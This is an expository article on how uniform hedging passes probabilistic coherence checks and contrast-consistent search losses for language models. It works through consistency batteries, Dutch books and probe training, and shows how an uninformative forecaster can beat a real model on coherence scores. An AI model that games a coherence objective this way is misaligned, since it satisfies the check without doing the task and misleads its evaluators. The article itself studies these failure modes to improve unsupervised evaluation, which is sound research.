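# Uniform hedging as a trivial solution of probabilistic coherence constraints

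## Coherent probabilities, probes and training without labels

Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should sum to 1, and they do. The answers are consistent but useless, because the model could give the same ones every day, in a desert or in a monsoon, and still pass the check.

Researchers score language models on coherence checks, and sometimes train on them, because the checks work even when nobody knows the right answers. But if assigning 0.5 to every statement gets the best possible score, a good score is no evidence of knowledge, and training for it may produce a model that always assigns 0.5.

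### Coherence and possible worlds

A set of probabilities is *coherent* when some single probability distribution could produce them all. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, state this for a list of events $E_1, \ldots, E_n$ with stated probabilities $q_1, \ldots, q_n$: the list is coherent if there is a probability measure $P$ such that $q_i = P(E_i)$ for every $i$. Particular rules follow from the definition, and each such rule is a *coherence constraint*. The one in the rain example is P(A) + P(not A) = 1. Another, from Hess and Levine's own weather example, is

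$$P(\text{warm and rainy}) + P(\text{cold and rainy}) = P(\text{rainy}).$$

Some constraints are inequalities. For example, P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) cannot exceed 1, because it equals the probability of "warm or rainy". This holds even if no one asked for that probability.

A model can satisfy one coherence constraint and violate another. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items with three mutually exclusive labels each. The sum of its probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average. But its probabilities for the three labels, which should also sum to 1, came to 1.14.

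A second way to describe coherence makes the trouble with hedging easier to see. A *possible world* is a logically consistent assignment of true or false to every statement; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) defines a "state of the world" in the same way. Suppose there are four statements about tomorrow: "rainy", "warm", "warm and rainy", and "cold and rainy", where cold means not warm. There are sixteen ways to mark them true or false, but only four are possible worlds, because the first two statements determine the other two. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove that a list of probabilities is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of possible worlds, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. They credit this result to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Any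 such weighting of the worlds therefore produces coherent answers when each statement's probability is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true.

The weight can be spread evenly, so that each of the four worlds gets 0.25. The answers are then 0.5 for "rainy", 0.5 for "warm", and 0.25 for each of the two combinations. This is the *uniform hedge*, the answers of someone who treats all possible worlds as equally likely. It is coherent for any set of statements, and working it out requires logic but no knowledge of the weather. It can differ from answering 0.5 throughout. Here, giving 0.5 to all four statements would break the constraint displayed above, because 0.5 + 0.5 is not 0.5. The two are the same when the only constraints are between questions and their own negations.

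### Hedging as a trivial solution

A *trivial solution* is an answer pattern that achieves the best score on an objective without using information about the questions. In Li and colleagues' test, a model could do this by giving 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every negated label. It would satisfy every identity in their battery perfectly and score better than Jev without reading any of the items. Partly to guard against coherent but uninformative answers, Li and colleagues also measured how often the label with the highest probability was the reference label (63.8 percent of items for Jev, 56.3 percent for the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B). This comparison distinguishes an informed model from an uninformed one, but it requires reference labels.

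The word *hedging* comes to this subject from weather forecasting, where it has two meanings. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained of forecasters who were "hedging" or "playing the system". In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he observed that working out how a forecast will affect one's score is often easier than working out the weather. In a note on forecast verification, the meteorologists Wilson and Ebert distinguish this technical sense, in which a forecaster announces something other than what he or she believes (for example, 20 percent when the private estimate is 50), from the dictionary sense, in which a forecaster avoids a definite commitment and spreads probability over several outcomes. The dictionary sense is the relevant one for coherence objectives, where hedging means giving answers that commit to nothing, such as 0.5 for every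 yes-no question.

An answer of 0.5 can be reasonable. Hess and Levine give the example of a coin flip, where 50 percent for heads is a perfectly good coherent belief. It is also the right answer for someone who has looked at the evidence and found it evenly balanced. Someone who has not considered the evidence can give the same number, so any penalty on 0.5 also penalizes real uncertainty.

### Scores that need outcomes

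Once outcomes are available, the standard way to tell the two apart is a *proper scoring rule*, a score computed from the forecast and the actual outcome. Its expected value is best when forecasters report their real probabilities. The best known is the *Brier score*, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if not.

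Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25, since the error is 0.5 whatever the outcome. A forecaster who answers 0.9 and is right nine times in ten scores $(1-0.9)^2 = 0.01$ on nine occasions and $(0-0.9)^2 = 0.81$ on the tenth, which averages to 0.09. If the same forecaster were right only seven times in ten, the average would be 0.25, the same as always answering 0.5, and if they were right less often than that, it would be worse.

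To see why the rule is proper, let $p$ be the probability one really holds and $x$ the one that one announces. The expected score is

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $x = p$ and nowhere else. Predd and colleagues work an example with $p = 0.6$: honesty has an expected penalty of 0.24, and announcing 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. They contrast this with a rule that takes the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square. There honesty costs 0.48 and announcing 0.65 costs only 0.47. Pushing on to a flat 1 would bring the cost down to 0.40, so an improper rule like this pays people to claim certainty that they do not have.

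Brier's 1950 data show how knowledge improves the score. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the 1950 figures are twice what the modern formula gives. In modern units, ten real forecasts scored 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so someone who knew only that proportion and forecast 0.3 each time would have scored 0.21. Forecasting 0.5 each time always scores 0.25. Knowing even the overall proportion of right answers therefore improves the score, and that proportion counts as *label information*, which is anything in a method that depends on which answers are correct.

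Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is a weaker test. If the answer to exactly half the questions in a set is "yes", a model that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated.

A theorem connects coherence with proper scoring, but it gives a forecaster no reason to stop hedging. Predd and colleagues prove that for every incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent one that scores better whatever happens. In an example from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), a model gives 0.5 to one candidate's election and 0.7 to the election of anybody else. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives a coherent pair, 0.4 and 0.6, and lowers the summed Brier penalty from 0.74 to 0.72 if the candidate wins and from 0.34 to 0.32 if not. The theorem also establishes that no alternative beats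 a *coherent* set of probabilities in every possible world. The uniform hedge, 0.5 and 0.5, is coherent and has a penalty of 0.5 in both worlds. Answering 0.9 and 0.1 would lower the penalty to 0.02 if the candidate wins but raise it to 1.62 if not, so the hedge looks worse only once someone knows the outcome.

### Why anyone would use coherence instead

People cannot find the correct answer to many questions, or cannot find it in time. Ordinary training depends on a large supply of *labels*, which are correct answers that somebody trusted has attached to questions. Forecasts are the mildest case, because their labels do arrive, though perhaps years later. The harder case is a task beyond the people who would do the labelling. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, write that a model trained to imitate people then reproduces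 their mistakes, and a model trained to produce text that people rate highly may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, expect the problem to get worse as models move into domains where human feedback is less reliable.

Logical relations between answers can be checked even without labels. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) bases its evaluation method on this. If a model gives 50 percent to Argentina winning the 2026 World Cup, it must give at least 50 percent to Argentina surviving the group stage, and a person with no view about football can check that it does. In general, the evaluator finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the model's answers are related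 in that way too. A violation shows that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one. Passing the check does not show that the answers are correct.

There is some evidence that coherence tracks accuracy. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven current frontier models for a probability directly, and also for the component probabilities from which the law of total probability gives the same quantity. In every model, larger gaps between the two estimates went with larger errors against the known truth (rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62). Potash points out that this is partly arithmetic, since when two estimates of one number disagree, at least one must be wrong. The models were also answering as best they could, with no reward for keeping the gap small, whereas a uniform hedge has no gap on any item.

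Evidence from people is less encouraging. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had five annotators judge which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent but 60 percent accurate. A model given true labels reached 80 percent, so the text contained information that the annotators had missed despite being consistent.

Despite this gap between consistency and accuracy, coherence is now used in training as well as evaluation. Wen and colleagues fine-tune models on labels that a search procedure chooses partly for their logical consistency, and the research organisation LawZero has proposed an objective that penalises inconsistent probabilities. Hedging matters more in training than in evaluation because optimisation pushes a model towards any pattern that satisfies the objective, even an uninformative one, unless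 the objective prevents it.

### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

The best-studied case trains a *probe*, a small classifier whose inputs are a language model's *activations*, or hidden states. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. They can carry information that the model's written answer does not. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged.

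Burns and colleagues use a linear probe with a sigmoid. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total $z$ through the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 2.2 becomes about 0.9, and −2.2 becomes about 0.1. The result serves as the probability that the text is true. With labels, the probe can be trained in the usual way, by adjusting the weights until true statements come out near 1 and false ones near 0.

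Training a probe without labels requires inputs whose truth values are related in a known way, such as contrast pairs. A *contrast pair* is a yes-no question written out twice, once with "Yes" appended and once with "No", as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If the question is clear, exactly one version is true, even if nobody knows which. The probe takes the model's activations on each version, usually those at the last token, and outputs a probability, $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version. Coherence requires that $p^+ + p^- = 1$.

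The two versions also differ in their last word, which is "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. A probe that detected only this word could output 1 for every "Yes" version and 0 for every "No" version. Its outputs would be coherent and fully decisive, but it would be answering "yes" to every question. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. This is meant to remove the effect of the word itself and leave the difference between true and false. Canavan and colleagues still prepare their data this way.

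Hedging is even easier for a probe to reach. If every weight and the constant are zero, then $z$ is zero for every input, and the probe always outputs 0.5 and 0.5. Burns and colleagues call this a "degenerate solution" of the consistency constraint. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), adds a term that rewards confident outputs to exclude it.

Whether such a term can exclude hedging without labels is a separate question from whether the answers that replace the hedge are closer to the truth. A probe's probability for the "Yes" version of the cat question may move from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1. If "Yes" is correct, its Brier score on that statement goes from 0.25 to 0.01 in the first case and to 0.81 in the second.

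## How to test whether hedging satisfies a set of constraints

You can test whether hedging satisfies a set of coherence constraints by writing each constraint as an equation or inequality, substituting the same number for every probability, and checking which constraints hold. You then repeat the check with the uniform hedge. The test needs no model, data or labels.

Both steps are worth doing. A constant answer is the easiest pattern for a model to learn, since the model can produce it without reading the question. The uniform hedge takes a little logic to work out, so constraints can rule out the constant answer and still allow the hedge.

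### A constant answer on ten checks

Paleka and colleagues built ten checks for language models that forecast events. Each check starts with one to three base questions, adds questions that follow from them logically, and compares the model's separate answers. In the table, F(P) is the forecaster's probability that P happens, and F(Q given P) is its probability that Q happens, assuming P does. The third column sets every probability to 0.5. The last column is for a more sophisticated hedger, discussed below.

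| Check | Constraint | Always 0.5 | Fair-coin hedger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1: passes | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Paraphrase (P and Q mean the same) | F(P) = F(Q) | 0.5 = 0.5: passes | 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Consequence (P implies Q) | F(P) ≤ F(Q) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5: passes | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 1 = 1: passes | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75 + 0.25 |
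| And | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5: passes | 0 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.5 |
| Or | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P or Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1: passes | 0.5 ≤ 0.75 ≤ 1 |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | 0.5 against 1: fails | 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25 |
| Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.25 against 0.5: fails | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| CondCond | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 0.125 against 0.5: fails | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
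| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25: passes | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 |

A constant forecast of 50 percent passes seven checks and fails three. Paleka and colleagues mention this problem but name only three of the checks it passes: paraphrase, expected evidence and negation.

Of the other four constraints, Consequence is an inequality that any two equal answers satisfy. The constant forecaster passes And-or, And, and Or because its answers are coherent for someone who is sure that P and Q will either both happen or both fail to happen. For that person, "P", "Q", "P and Q" and "P or Q" are the same event, so all four can have probability 0.5, even though 0.5 seems too high for "P and Q" and too low for "P or Q". The same person must give "Q but not P" probability 0 and "Q given P" probability 1. The constant forecaster gives 0.5 to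 both, so it fails But and Cond.

How badly does the constant fail? Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit it offers. They treat the forecaster's probabilities as prices in a market and compute the largest profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. A check counts as failed when this profit reaches 0.01, which is roughly what a forecaster gives away by assigning 0.5 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation. Their formula for Cond is

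$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{F(P)\,F(Q \text{ given } P)\,F(P \text{ and } Q)} + \sqrt{(1-F(P)\,F(Q \text{ given } P))(1-F(P \text{ and } Q))}\right),$$

and with 0.5 everywhere it comes to 0.069, about seven times the threshold. The same kind of calculation gives 0.170 for But and 0.185 for CondCond. The seven other checks contribute zero, so the average over all ten is about 0.04. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024 that Paleka and colleagues tested, averaged 0.06. On this aggregate score, then, a forecaster that never reads a question would have beaten a model that was trying to answer.

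The test can also use a variable in place of a specific number. If every answer is $c$, six of the ten constraints hold for any $c$ between 0 and 1: paraphrase, consequence, and-or, and, or, and expected evidence. The negation constraint becomes $2c = 1$, so $c$ must be 0.5. The But constraint becomes $c = 2c$, so $c$ must be 0. Cond and CondCond become $c^2 = c$ and $c^3 = c$, which allow only 0 and 1. No constant passes all ten, but always answering 0 passes every constraint except negation. Someone might drop the negation check because it looks too elementary to be informative, but without it a forecaster could pass the whole battery by answering 0 to everything.

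### The fair-coin hedger

The constant fails three checks only because it takes no account of the words "and", "but" and "given". A hedger who understands those words can pass all ten by treating P, Q and R as three independent fair coins. This gives eight equally likely worlds, and the hedger's answer to any question is the share of them in which the statement is true. "P and Q" is true in two of the eight, so it gets 0.25. "P or Q" is true in six, so it gets 0.75. For "Q given P", the hedger looks only at the four worlds where P is true, finds Q true in two of them, and answers 0.5. The last column of the table shows the results.

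The test doesn't depend on what the questions are about. In one example from Paleka and colleagues, the questions are whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy by the same date, and whether both will happen. The fair-coin hedger answers 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The US law and the Canadian policy may well make each other more likely, but a hedger who ignores that possibility violates no constraint, because the connection is factual, not logical. Another example concerns the space industry's revenues, first on their own and then supposing that the Democratic Party wins or fails to win the House of Representatives. Here the hedger answers 0.5 throughout.

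Paleka and colleagues expected that passing a variety of checks would be difficult "without a consistent world model". Strictly speaking, the hedger has one, though it has nothing to do with the world that the questions are about. Paleka and colleagues' second way of measuring violations uses as its standard a forecaster that draws many samples from a model of the world and reports how often each event occurs, and three coins are a consistent model of this kind.

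The calculation changes when statements are logically related. Suppose P and Q say that two different candidates will win the same election. "P and Q" is now impossible, and the fair-coin answer of 0.25 for it is incoherent, even though it still satisfies the ten formulas in the table. A third outcome, that somebody else wins, leaves three possible worlds. The uniform hedge becomes 1/3 for P, 1/3 for Q, 2/3 for "P or Q" and 0 for "P and Q". Likewise, if P implies Q, the world in which P is true and Q is false drops out. P is then true in one of the three remaining worlds and Q in two, so the hedge is 1/3 and 2/3. (Answering 0.5 to both is coherent too, but it is no longer the uniform hedge.)

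If exactly one of $k$ options is correct, there are $k$ possible worlds, one for each option. Each option is true in one of them, so the uniform hedge gives it $1/k$ and gives "not this option" $(k-1)/k$. The battery of Li and colleagues has three mutually exclusive labels. Answering 0.5 everywhere passes their negation check, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but the three labels then sum to 1.5 instead of 1. Giving each label 1/3 and its negation 2/3 satisfies both constraints. Li and colleagues also note that any coherent answers to their questions must average 1/3 over the labels, and that a label statement is true one time in three. The hedge therefore also has the right average, so a check of overall calibration would not detect it.

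Whether a constant answer of 0.5 passes Potash's test of the law of total probability depends on the number of hidden states. One item asks whether a textile plant will close and whether a newspaper is careful or careless. The newspaper must be one or the other, so the constant gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, which matches the 0.5 it assigns to the closure directly. In another group of items, the hidden state is one of three possible faults in a machine, and the constant gives 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 instead of 0.5. In log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, this is a gap of 1.1, three times the average gap of the least coherent model that Potash tested. A hedger who assigns 1/3 to each fault and 0.5 to everything else has a gap of zero.

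Potash keeps only items whose true probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, since coherence would otherwise "hold trivially near 0 or 1". This sensibly guards against one easy way of passing, but it doesn't affect the hedger because the filter restricts the true probabilities and not the answers. Potash's separate measure of accuracy does expose the hedger. For example, the true probability that the textile plant closes, given the evidence in the prompt, is 0.307, so an answer of 0.5 is off by 0.81 in log-odds.

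The word "uniform" is still ambiguous, because worlds can be counted in two ways. The But check asks about P, "Q but not P", and "P or Q". If P is true, the answers are the same whether or not Q is true. Counting the distinct patterns of true and false answers therefore gives three worlds and a hedge of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, while counting the combinations of P and Q gives four worlds and a hedge of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75. Both hedges are coherent, and neither uses any information about whether P or Q is true. But a hedger who switched between them would give P a probability of 1/3 in one check and 0.5 in another. Anyone testing a whole set of checks should therefore fix the list of base statements first and count worlds over all of them.

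### Why some hedge always passes

Adding more constraints that come from logic alone cannot exclude hedging, for a geometric reason.

Take three statements from the weather example: "warm", "rainy", and "warm and rainy". Each possible world is a list of ones and zeros, one for each statement. There are four such lists, (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), which can be plotted as points in three-dimensional space. The coherent answers, being weighted averages of these points, fill what Hess and Levine call the *convex hull* of the worlds, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all of them. Here it is a tetrahedron, and each of its four faces corresponds to an inequality:

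- P(warm and rainy) ≥ 0
- P(warm) ≥ P(warm and rainy)
- P(rainy) ≥ P(warm and rainy)
- 1 + P(warm and rainy) ≥ P(warm) + P(rainy)

The uniform hedge, (0.5, 0.5, 0.25), is the average of the four corners. It satisfies every inequality by a margin of 0.25. The constant answer, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), is the midpoint of the edge between "both", (1, 1, 1), and "neither", (0, 0, 0). It satisfies the two middle inequalities with equality.

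The same holds for any number of statements. Suppose a constraint has the form $a \cdot q \geq c$, where $q$ is the list of answers and $a$ a list of coefficients, and suppose that each of the $N$ possible worlds $v_1, \ldots, v_N$ satisfies it. Then so does their average, because

$$a \cdot \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a \cdot v_j \geq c.$$

The argument also covers linear equations, since an equation is a pair of inequalities. Its contrapositive is more useful for designing an objective. If the uniform hedge violates a linear constraint, then at least one possible world violates it too, so the constraint excludes something that logic permits. For instance, "P(rainy) ≥ 0.9" would exclude the hedge, but it is a claim about the weather rather than a requirement of logic.

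Adding a statement to a battery adds a coordinate to every world, and adding a newly recognised logical relation removes some worlds. The actual world is never removed, so there is always at least one world to average over. The hedger has to recompute the average, which takes more logical skill each time, but never has to find out which world is the actual one.

Conditional answers need a separate argument because "Q given P" is a ratio, and averages of coherent ratios can be incoherent. For example, if the answers to Cond are listed in the order P, "Q given P", "P and Q", then (0.2, 0.2, 0.04) and (0.8, 0.8, 0.64) are both coherent. Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0.34), is incoherent because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.34. The hedger avoids this by assigning weights to the worlds first and then dividing, so that F(Q given P) is F(P and Q) divided by F(P). The uniform hedge gives every possible world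 some weight, so F(P) is zero, and the division fails, only if P is impossible.

Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversarial program write checks that a forecaster is likely to fail. Such a program would soon find the But or Cond check, which a forecaster that always answers 0.5 fails. It would never find a check that a hedger who counts worlds correctly fails.

All this assumes a clear line between logic and fact, which mathematics lacks. A true theorem is true in every possible world, so its only coherent probability is 1, and full coherence about mathematics would require knowing all the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses a person who considers a logical truth but has no idea whether it is one. For this person, a confidence of 0.5 seems more reasonable than certainty, yet it breaks the rules of probability. A sufficiently demanding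 set of constraints would therefore exclude hedging on mathematical questions. Practical batteries are far less demanding. One that only compares a theorem with its negation still accepts 0.5 for each, because it leaves out the long chain of logical relations that would prove the theorem.

### Sure losses and better scores

Although coherence does not rule out the hedge, the classic argument for valuing coherence is about betting. Suppose a person's probability for a statement is also the price, in dollars, at which they will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A *Dutch book* is a set of such trades that loses the person money in every possible world. The Dutch book theorem says that anyone whose prices break the rules of probability is vulnerable to a Dutch book.

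For example, a bookmaker can use the encyclopedia's recipe to turn the constant forecaster's failure on the But constraint into a sure loss for the forecaster. The bookmaker sells the forecaster a ticket on P and a ticket on "Q but not P" for 50 cents each, then buys a ticket on "P or Q" from the forecaster for 50 cents. The forecaster is now down 50 cents. If P or Q happens, exactly one of the forecaster's two tickets pays $1, and the forecaster owes the bookmaker $1 on the third. If neither happens, no ticket pays, so the forecaster loses 50 cents in every case. The fair-coin hedger pays 50 cents and 25 cents for the first two tickets and receives 75 cents for the third, so the same trades cost it nothing.

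John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem in 1955. If the prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Hess and Levine's geometry covers both directions. A list of incoherent answers lies outside the convex hull, so it violates the inequality for at least one face, and the coefficients of that inequality give the stakes for a Dutch book. A list inside the hull satisfies every face's inequality, so no Dutch book can be made against it.

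With a large set of statements, it can be hard to tell whether a Dutch book exists. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Dutch books and decision theory: an introduction* sketches a proof that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. This limits the hedger somewhat, because hedging requires knowing which worlds are possible. It doesn't affect the ten checks above, since none involves more than eight worlds.

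The theorem of Predd and colleagues makes a similar point about forecasting scores, and its proof shows what kind of improvement coherence brings. With the Brier score, the total penalty for a list of answers is its squared distance from the actual world. Let $f$ be an incoherent list and let $g$ be the nearest point to it in the convex hull. Then for every possible world $v$,

$$\|v - g\|^2 \leq \|v - f\|^2 - \|g - f\|^2.$$

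So $g$ is closer than $f$ to every world, and scores better whatever happens. The same result holds for other proper scoring rules, but the proof uses a different measure of separation, a Bregman divergence, instead of squared distance. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) covers conditional forecasts, which are penalized only if their condition comes true. For these too, the coherent forecasts are the same under every bounded, continuous and strictly proper scoring rule.

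The theorem replaces the constant forecaster's hedge with another hedge. For the But constraint, the constant forecaster answers (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the nearest coherent list is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), which is the uniform hedge over the three possible patterns of answers. A trader would move the market to these same prices to collect the guaranteed profit of 0.170. The correction lowers the penalty from 0.75 to 0.67 in every world, but it is the same for every pair of questions P and Q, so it cannot contain any information about either of them.

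The theorem gives no reason to replace coherent answers, since no other list of answers scores better than a coherent one in every world. Even the entirely correct answers on the But constraint would score worse than the hedge if the facts were different.

Suppose an opponent knows which events are likely and buys tickets from the hedger at 50 cents, each paying $1 if an event with a 90% chance happens. The hedger loses 40 cents per ticket on average. This is not a Dutch book, because the hedger might win on any given ticket, and neither theorem rules it out. Such a hedger would score perfectly on all ten checks in Paleka and colleagues' battery. Paleka and colleagues find that some of the checks correlate with accuracy among real forecasters, but those forecasters were not hedging deliberately. To exclude the hedge, an objective needs something other than coherence constraints, such as known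 outcomes or a penalty on hedging.

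## The confidence term in contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe with a consistency loss and a *confidence loss*. A probe that always answers 0.5 satisfies the consistency loss perfectly, but the confidence loss penalises it, so 0.5 is no longer the best answer. The confidence loss is a *decisiveness term*, a term added to a coherence objective to penalise hedging. It needs no labels, but it gives a confident wrong answer the same score as a confident right one, and it penalises 0.5 even when 0.5 is correct.

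### The procedure

Burns and colleagues train the probe on contrast pairs, which can end in "Yes" and "No" or in other labels, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for film reviews. By default, they take the activations from the language model's last layer.

Subtracting each group's average activation from the "Yes" and "No" versions gives a linear probe's sigmoid input $z$ exactly the same average over both groups, so the probe cannot give one group higher values of $z$ on average just because of the last word. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, which they consider less essential.

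Call the probe's output $a$ for the "Yes" version and $b$ for the "No" version. The two losses for the pair are

$$\text{consistency loss} = (a + b - 1)^2, \qquad \text{confidence loss} = \min(a, b)^2.$$

The consistency loss is zero when the outputs sum to 1. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller output, so it is zero when at least one output is 0. CCS adds the two losses and averages the result over all pairs. Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random starting weights and keep the run with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels.

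To answer a question, the trained probe combines its two outputs. Both $a$ and $1 - b$ are estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes", and they may differ slightly, so Burns and colleagues take their average, $\frac{1}{2}(a + 1 - b)$. Outputs of 0.7 and 0.4, for example, give 0.65. (The loss does not settle whether a high value means "yes" or "no", and their evaluation uses labels to decide.)

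The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when $a$ is larger than $b$. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) points out that the final answer therefore depends only on the difference between the two activations. Outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 give the same answer as 0.99 and 0.01. The confidence loss can change the answers only by changing which weights the probe learns.

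Averaging also hides incoherence, because the averaged probabilities of "yes" and "no" always sum to 1. For example, the incoherent outputs 0 and 0 become 0.5 and 0.5. Checking a probe's coherence therefore requires looking at its outputs before averaging.

### What the combined loss favours

The table gives the losses for five pairs of outputs.

| Outputs (a, b) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
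|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The pairs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same total, although they are opposite answers to the same question. Swapping $a$ and $b$ changes nothing in either formula. For "Are cats mammals?", one pair is right and the other is wrong, and the loss is 0.01 both times. (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any set of yes-no answers at all can reach zero loss.)

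A trained CCS probe can reach a low loss without reliably distinguishing true sentences from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained CCS probes on simple factual sentences and their negations, using activations from Meta's LLaMA 30b. At the last layer the loss fell to 0.009, but accuracy was only 55 percent. The probe's average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not". They had normalised the two groups separately, but that only makes the averages equal, and the probe had a hidden layer that let it use other differences between the groups.

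The last row of the table shows why the confidence loss does not work alone. A probe with a large negative constant and no other weights outputs 0 for every statement, so its confidence loss is zero even though it classifies both members of every pair as false. The consistency loss rules out this solution, and the confidence loss is still needed to rule out 0.5 for both members.

For a linear probe, the outputs sum to 1 exactly when the two totals are opposites, such as 2.2 and −2.2. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) describe CCS geometrically as a search for a flat boundary in activation space that separates the two members of each pair and lies equally far from both. A hedging probe with totals of 0 and 0 meets the equal-distance condition but does not separate the pair.

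Once such a boundary exists, a probe can become more confident just by scaling up its weights and constant. If it outputs 0.6 and 0.4, multiplying both by ten changes the outputs to 0.98 and 0.02. The totals are still opposites, so the consistency loss stays at zero, while the confidence loss falls from 0.16 to 0.0003 without changing any of the probe's answers. A low confidence loss may therefore be due only to large weights.

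A short calculation also shows how training leaves the hedge. Start with a probe whose weights are all zero and whose output is a constant $k$, and add a small weight vector $w$. Because the activations have an average of zero in each group, the consistency loss does not change to first order. The confidence loss changes by about

$$-k^2(1-k) \times \text{average of } |w \cdot (\phi^+ - \phi^-)|,$$

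where $\phi^+$ and $\phi^-$ are the normalised activations of a pair. This is negative for every direction in which the two versions differ at all. The probe therefore does not get stuck at a constant answer, but what draws it away is any difference between the versions, and the loss falls fastest along the direction where they differ most. That direction need not have anything to do with truth.

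An experiment by Fry and colleagues is consistent with this account. They replaced the CCS loss with one that doesn't use probabilities and favours directions along which the members of each pair lie far apart and the midpoints of the pairs lie close to zero. With a suitable balance between these two criteria, the directions it found had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 to those from CCS (1 would mean the same direction). Separate CCS runs had a similarity of only 0.78 to each other.

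### The best constant answer

The table shows another side effect. Always answering 0.4 has a lower loss than always answering 0.5, even though 0.4 and 0.4 do not sum to 1. If both outputs equal $k$, the total loss is

$$(2k - 1)^2 + k^2 = 5k^2 - 4k + 1.$$

If both probabilities equal a constant $k$, the derivative of the loss is $10k - 4$, which is zero at $k = 0.4$, where the loss is 0.2. The confidence loss therefore makes the best constant answer incoherent, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 0.8 instead of 1.

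Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, uses this 0.2 as a benchmark. A probe with a higher loss on new questions does worse on its own objective than one that ignores its input. Some of the trained probes that Roger tested had losses above 0.2. They often gave high outputs to both versions of a question, or low outputs to both. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.9 have a loss of 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. The probes' accuracy was still high, because an answer is correct whenever the right version gets the larger output.

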